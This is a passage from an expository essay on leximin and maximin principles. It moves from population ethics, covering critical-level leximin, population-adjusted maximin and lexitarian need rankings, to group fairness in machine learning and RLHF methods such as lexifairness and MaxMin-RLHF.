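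Critical-level leximin gives a better answer here. With a critical level of 5, it fills out the lone person's list with 5s, so the hundred billion rank higher however happy that person is. But if one of the hundred billion is at 4.9, a lone person at 5 ranks higher. Any large real population would probably include someone below the critical level, so the advantage is limited.

Zuber tries to give population size some weight without letting it dominate. The rule, population-adjusted maximin, scores a population by its lowest welfare level. If that level is positive, we multiply it by a factor that never falls as the population grows. If it is zero or negative, we leave it unchanged. In one version, the factors for one, two, three and four people are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2 without reaching it. The population (9, 9) scores 13.5, while (5.1, 5.1, 5.1) scores about 8.9.

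| Choice | Critical-level leximin (level 5) | Position by position | Population-adjusted maximin (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) or (5.1, 5.1, 5.1) | The three at 5.1 | The two at 9 | The two at 9 |
| (1, 3) or (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| (9) or (9, 1) | (9) | (9) | (9) |
| One person at 101, or 100 billion at 100 | 100 billion | One person | 100 billion |
| One person at 201, or 100 billion at 100 | 100 billion | One person | One person |

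Zuber proves that a rule of this type avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when its factors have an upper limit. With a limit of 2, no number of people below 50 can be better than one person at 100. If the factor were the number of people, enough lives at 1 would be better than any population. All rules of this type also avoid the sadistic conclusion that it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than people with lives worth living.

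They all violate mere addition, but less severely than the position-by-position rule does. Adding a second person to (9) is an improvement if that person is above 6, since 1.5 × 6 = 9. In a large population the factor hardly changes as people are added, so the new person only has to be about as well off as the worst-off person, rather than the best-off. This seems to me the most reasonable of the three thresholds, though one very happy person alone can still rank above a population of any size.

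The rule also has a fault that comes from maximin. If someone is already at −10, adding a million more people at −10 changes nothing. Zuber concedes that this is probably not a good feature, and gives a leximin version that avoids it. That version applies the factor to every positive level, then fills the shorter list with its own highest level, or with 0 if that level is negative. If one person is at −10, adding another at −5 now makes things worse, because (−10, −5) is compared with (−10, 0).

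Stroppa instead looks for a solution that uses finite weights and limits how much any one life can contribute. To illustrate, let a life at welfare w contribute 1/5 − 1/w, for positive w. One person can never contribute more than 0.2, while two people at 100 contribute 0.38 in total, so having those two is better than having one person at any welfare level. Lives below 5 count negatively, which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

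The drawback is that some absolute priority returns. Raising one person from 5 to 6 adds about 0.033. Raising someone from 31 can never add that much, however large the gain, because they are already too close to the limit. Stroppa accepts this and argues that any theory that avoids the Monstrous Conclusion needs something similar. But the priority holds only against one person at a time, since gains to several people at 31 can add up to more.

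### Ranking needs instead of people

Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, give absolute priority to certain kinds of need rather than to the worst-off people. They object that under leximin, if the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, no amount of food for millions of others could justify reducing this to 390 grams. Their "lexitarian" rule sorts needs into ranked classes. Within each class, it adds up how well people's needs are met, and it moves on to the next class only if the totals in the higher one are equal.

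If food is in the top class and recreational space travel is in a lower one, no number of space trips can make up for a loss of food. But enough additional food for others can outweigh one person's loss of ten grams of food. Whether two needs belong in the same class depends on whether enough of one could outweigh the other. For example, is there some number of children whose loss of education would be worse than one child going hungry? Rusonik and colleagues leave such questions to society. Leximin is a special case of their approach, with an endless hierarchy of classes, each based on whether people reach a certain level of welfare.

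The change also affects how the rule treats new people. Two of its axioms are that any population is at least as good as none, and that adding the same group to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking. Together they imply that adding people never makes things worse, so the rule satisfies mere addition. This is partly because the rule never counts a life as not worth living, a judgement its authors don't want a planner to make. They note that dropping the first axiom would allow negative values and a critical level.

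Whether the repugnant conclusion follows then depends on how we group goods into classes. Suppose the top class counts only how many people have enough to eat. Ten billion well-fed people are then better than any number of starving ones. But ten billion and one people who have only enough to eat are also better than ten billion who have education, friendship and art as well. The one extra person decides the comparison, as with the eleven people at 5.1 under critical-level leximin. If we put all these goods in one class, education, friendship and art can make up for having one person fewer, but enough meagre lives can then outweigh the flourishing ones.

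Strict ranking is also awkward for actual budgets, because totals in the top class are almost never exactly equal. A government that followed it literally would never fund an opera while more money could still improve anyone's nutrition. Rusonik and colleagues reply that we can measure needs only roughly, so a government may spend on lower classes when the amounts would make no noticeable difference to higher ones. But many such amounts could add up to a noticeable difference, so the government would have to judge its spending as a whole rather than one grant at a time.

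## Leximin in AI systems that serve several groups

A bank may use one model to predict whether each applicant will repay a loan, and a company may offer one chatbot to all its customers. A change that improves such a system for some groups can make it worse for others. Machine learning researchers have used maximin and leximin to settle these conflicts, first for prediction errors and later for training language models.

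### Minimizing the highest group error

Suppose a model predicts which children are at risk of harm at home, and it is wrong more often for some ethnic groups than for others. A common remedy is to require equal error rates. Diana, Gill and colleagues object in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021) that a model can meet this requirement by getting worse for some groups without getting better for any. If one group's error rate can't fall below 30% and another's is 10%, making them equal means raising the 10% to 30%.

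Minimax group fairness instead requires the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. This is maximin applied to error rates, where lower is better. No group has a higher error rate under this model than under one that gives every group the same rate. That shared rate is also the equal-error model's highest, so it can't be below the minimax model's highest rate, which no group exceeds.

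The result depends on which errors we count. If we count only false alarms, a model that never raises an alarm is perfectly fair by this standard. Diana and colleagues also propose a compromise that caps every group's error and then minimizes overall error. Raising the cap slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot.

When there are more than two groups, models with the same highest group error can have very different errors for the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced lexifairness. Among the models with the lowest possible highest error, it selects those with the lowest second-highest error, then the lowest third-highest, and so on.

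Finding such a model is harder than defining it. Suppose two models have group errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each has a second-highest error of 0, but choosing between them by coin flip gives (0.25, 0.25), so mixing two good solutions can produce a bad one. Standard optimization methods need mixtures of acceptable solutions to be acceptable too. The algorithm gets around this by working with sums:

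1. Find the lowest ceiling that every group's error can meet.
2. Keep that ceiling, and find the lowest one that the sum of any two groups' errors can meet.
3. Keep both, and do the same for any three groups, then any four, and so on.

Once the highest error is as low as it can be, lowering the largest sum of two errors lowers the second-highest error. Each round is a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor sorts the groups by error, finds the ceiling that the current model exceeds by the most, and puts extra weight on the groups involved. The learner then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. Averaging the learner's models over many turns gives an approximate solution. With 20 groups there are 184,756 possible sets of ten, but the auditor only has to check the ten groups with the highest errors, because their sum is always the largest.

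### When a tiny difference decides

Leximin ignores the size of gains and losses, so small mistakes in estimating group errors can change which model it picks. Suppose model A has group errors of (0.300, 0.290, 0.290) and model B has (0.301, 0.100, 0.100). Exact lexifairness picks A, although B cuts two groups' errors by almost two thirds. Measuring A's highest error as 0.302 instead of 0.300 would reverse the choice.

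Diana and colleagues show why we can't repair this by calculating the exact lexifair errors and accepting any model that comes within a small margin of each. Suppose we can use a model with errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0), one with (0.502, 0, 0.5), or a random mixture of the two. The first is exactly lexifair. But if we overestimate the lowest achievable ceiling by just 0.001, an even mixture also meets it, with errors of (0.501, 0.25, 0.25). The algorithm selects this mixture because its second-highest error is 0.25 instead of 0.5. However, its third-highest error is 0.25 instead of 0, which is far outside any small margin.

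Their definition instead allows a margin at each step and sets later targets using only the models that passed the earlier steps. A model is approximately lexifair if it passes for some choice of margins no larger than a set limit. With a limit of 0.002, A passes if the first margin is zero, and B passes if it is 0.001 or more. A small measurement error no longer disqualifies a reasonable model, but both A and B qualify, so we still have to choose between them.

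Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, propose a version that would choose B. This version always uses the full margin, so A and B both pass the first step, but only B passes the second.

Ignoring small differences can make choices inconsistent. Consider four options, adapted from an example by Henzinger and colleagues, which give two groups utilities of (0, 0.62), (0.01, 0.58), (0.02, 0.54) and (0.03, 0.50). If we compare them in pairs and ignore differences of up to 0.02, each option beats the next, but the last beats the first. The full-margin rule avoids this cycle and picks (0.01, 0.58). However, if (0.03, 0.50) becomes unavailable, the rule switches to (0, 0.62). Under exact leximin, removing an option that wasn't chosen never changes the choice.

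### Which people or groups are worst off?

Lexifairness compares group averages, which can hide badly off individuals. Suppose the four members of group 1 have welfare levels of 1, 9, 9 and 9, and all four members of group 2 have 5. The averages are 7 and 5, so a rule that favours the worst-off group helps group 2, although the worst-off person is in group 1. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) makes this objection to maximin measures based on group averages. It suggests using the average welfare of the worst-off 5% of individuals, so that a single outlier doesn't decide the result.

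Rawls also lets gains offset losses within a group, but his worst-off group contains only people with low incomes or few prospects. A group defined by sex or ethnicity usually includes people at every level of income and prospects.

Comparing only individuals also misses inequality between groups. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six equally talented people earning 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one case, members of two groups alternate along the pay scale. In the other, the three lowest earners all belong to a marginalized group. Leximin ranks the two cases equally because it ignores who holds which position. Hertweck and colleagues therefore treat discrimination between groups as a separate question from how well the worst-off individuals do.

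When a model's prediction for each person is either right or wrong, leximin among individuals would rank models the same way as the sum rule. Each person's error is 0 or 1, so the model with fewer mistakes ranks higher under both rules. Lexifairness differs from overall accuracy in this case only because it averages errors within groups.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, keep the groups but change how we measure their position. They start from a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and ask how much of the achievable improvement each group gets:

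share = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

| | Baseline error | Lowest achievable error | Model's error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Group 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 10% |

The worst-off group is group 1 if we compare errors and group 2 if we compare shares. Han and colleagues maximize the lowest share. With more than two groups, maximizing the lowest share can leave room to improve some groups without harming others, so they apply leximin to the shares. They don't address how to compute the leximin version efficiently.

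In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes. One existing method minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error achievable for that group. It gives non-white workers a share of 82% and white workers a share of −74%, which means its predictions for white workers are worse than the baseline. Maximizing the lowest share gives both groups 57%. Such imbalances are common. The two groups had roughly similar room for improvement in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor.

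Shares are useful because rescaling one group's errors doesn't change them. But a group counts as well served once it has most of what the model can give it, however little that is. Sen's disabled person got 24 of the 30 units of income under leximin. Equalizing shares, with no income as the baseline, gives each person 15, because the disability halves both the welfare the person gets and the most they could get, leaving their share unchanged.

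### Training a chatbot on conflicting preferences

Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A "reward model" learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

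P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices scores A about 1.39 higher than B. How often the chatbot gives A depends on how strongly we then train it to seek high rewards, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. If the chatbot originally gives both answers equally often, it will give A 80% of the time at a strength of 1, 94% at 2 and 98% at 3. With no limit on the strength, it always gives A, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens even for the narrowest majority.

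With more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, a pooled reward model follows the Borda rule from voting theory, ranking answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C. But if developers first replace the individual choices with majority votes, as many do, A wins.

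In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward model for each group. They need to know in advance how many groups there are, but not who belongs to each. The method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward.

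Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a single reward model, trained on pooled data from two groups, predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equally large, its accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained a model with seven billion parameters in different ways and compared the resulting chatbots on three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often each group preferred each chatbot's answers to the original model's. In the 10:1 column, the first group is the majority.

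| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minority does 10 to 15 percentage points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 pooled model, and the majority doesn't appear to lose anything. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the controversial part of maximin, which is accepting large losses for the majority for the sake of a small gain to the minority. The test used only 50 prompts, and another language model, GPT-4, simulated the people and judged the answers.

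### From maximin to leximin, and the alternatives

MaxMin-RLHF uses maximin, not leximin. It also penalizes changes from the original chatbot, so if several chatbots are equally good for the worst-off group, it picks the one closest to the original rather than the one best for the second-worst-off group.

None of the 2025 and 2026 work discussed here trains a language model with full leximin. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a general method for finding a lottery over outcomes that is optimal under leximin. The method works if we can maximize any weighted sum of people's utilities. The paper applies it to dividing goods, giving away tickets and public budgeting. In principle, someone could also use it to choose between chatbots, since training can maximize a weighted sum of group rewards. But the method applies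 leximin to people's expected utilities before the draw, so some people might still do badly afterwards.

Cost may be one reason developers don't go further. *MPO* (2025) describes even MaxMin-RLHF as unstable and expensive, because it needs several reward models and has to balance competing goals. A milder approach gives extra but finite weight to low rewards, as a prioritarian would. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) does this for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for groups of people.

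Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared several rules using real people's choices. Their largest language-model test used 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. They estimated each person's utilities, setting zero at the welfare that person would get if the system chose between answers at random. Some people ended up below zero under the sum rule, under pooled RLHF and under a rule that follows a randomly chosen person. They then maximized total welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare. This removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of that decline.

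Setting the minimum welfare level as high as possible gives maximin, with ties broken by total welfare. This can be very restrictive when every individual counts separately. If just two people have exactly opposite preferences, one loses whatever the other gains, so the highest possible minimum is zero. Choosing at random already achieves that minimum, however much everyone else could gain from a better system.

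Kim and colleagues instead propose proportionality, where the chance of giving an answer roughly matches the share of people who like it best. Suppose again that 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, and everyone gets 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The sum rule always gives A, proportionality gives A about 80% of the time, and maximin gives A half the time, as it would even if 99% preferred A. Proportionality depends on how many people prefer each answer, but not on how much they care or how badly off they are.

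### Choices don't show who is worst off

Maximin and leximin both require comparing how well off different groups are, but RLHF data doesn't provide these level comparisons. The formula for predicting choices uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward.

| | Chatbot M | Chatbot N | Higher minimum | Higher total |
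|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards for groups 1 and 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | N | N |
| After adding 5 to group 2's rewards | 3, 6 | 2, 8 | M | N |

Both rows fit the same choices equally well, so we can't determine from people's choices whether maximin favours M or N. I think this is the most serious problem with methods like MaxMin-RLHF, because the group they protect may score lowest only because of how the reward models happened to be scaled.

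The sum rule doesn't depend on these starting points, but it does require comparable units. The formula treats consistent choices as a sign of large differences in reward. Someone who always prefers shorter answers may therefore seem to care more than someone who hesitates between two answers about something that matters a lot to them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set everyone's zero at the same baseline, which removes the arbitrary starting points. Measuring each group's share of its achievable improvement, as Han and colleagues do for prediction, would also remove the arbitrary units. But "worst off" would then mean gaining least from the chatbot rather than having the worst life or the greatest need, so a rich group with unusual tastes could get priority. To apply leximin as Sen understood it, we would need other information about people's well-being and a reason to think that a chatbot's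 answers affect it.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Another approach is to ask people which principle an AI system should follow. Weidinger and colleagues did this in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, 2023). In one version, each participant played a game with three computer-controlled players, each gathering wood from their own field. Some fields had many trees and others had few. An AI assistant could mainly help the players with dense fields, which would produce the most wood overall, or mainly help the worst-off players.

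Some participants chose between these principles without knowing which field they would get, while others already knew. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference. Those who had chosen without knowing were more likely to stand by their choice after learning which field they had, even when changing it would have benefited them.

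This result supports Rawls more than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments did. But Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither was the guaranteed minimum that was popular in those experiments. Someone who gives the worst-off extra but finite weight could make the same choice as a supporter of leximin. The assistant was also distributing extra help, so participants didn't have to decide whether a small gain for one person could justify large losses for others. And the game made it easy to see who was worst off, because everyone could count the trees.
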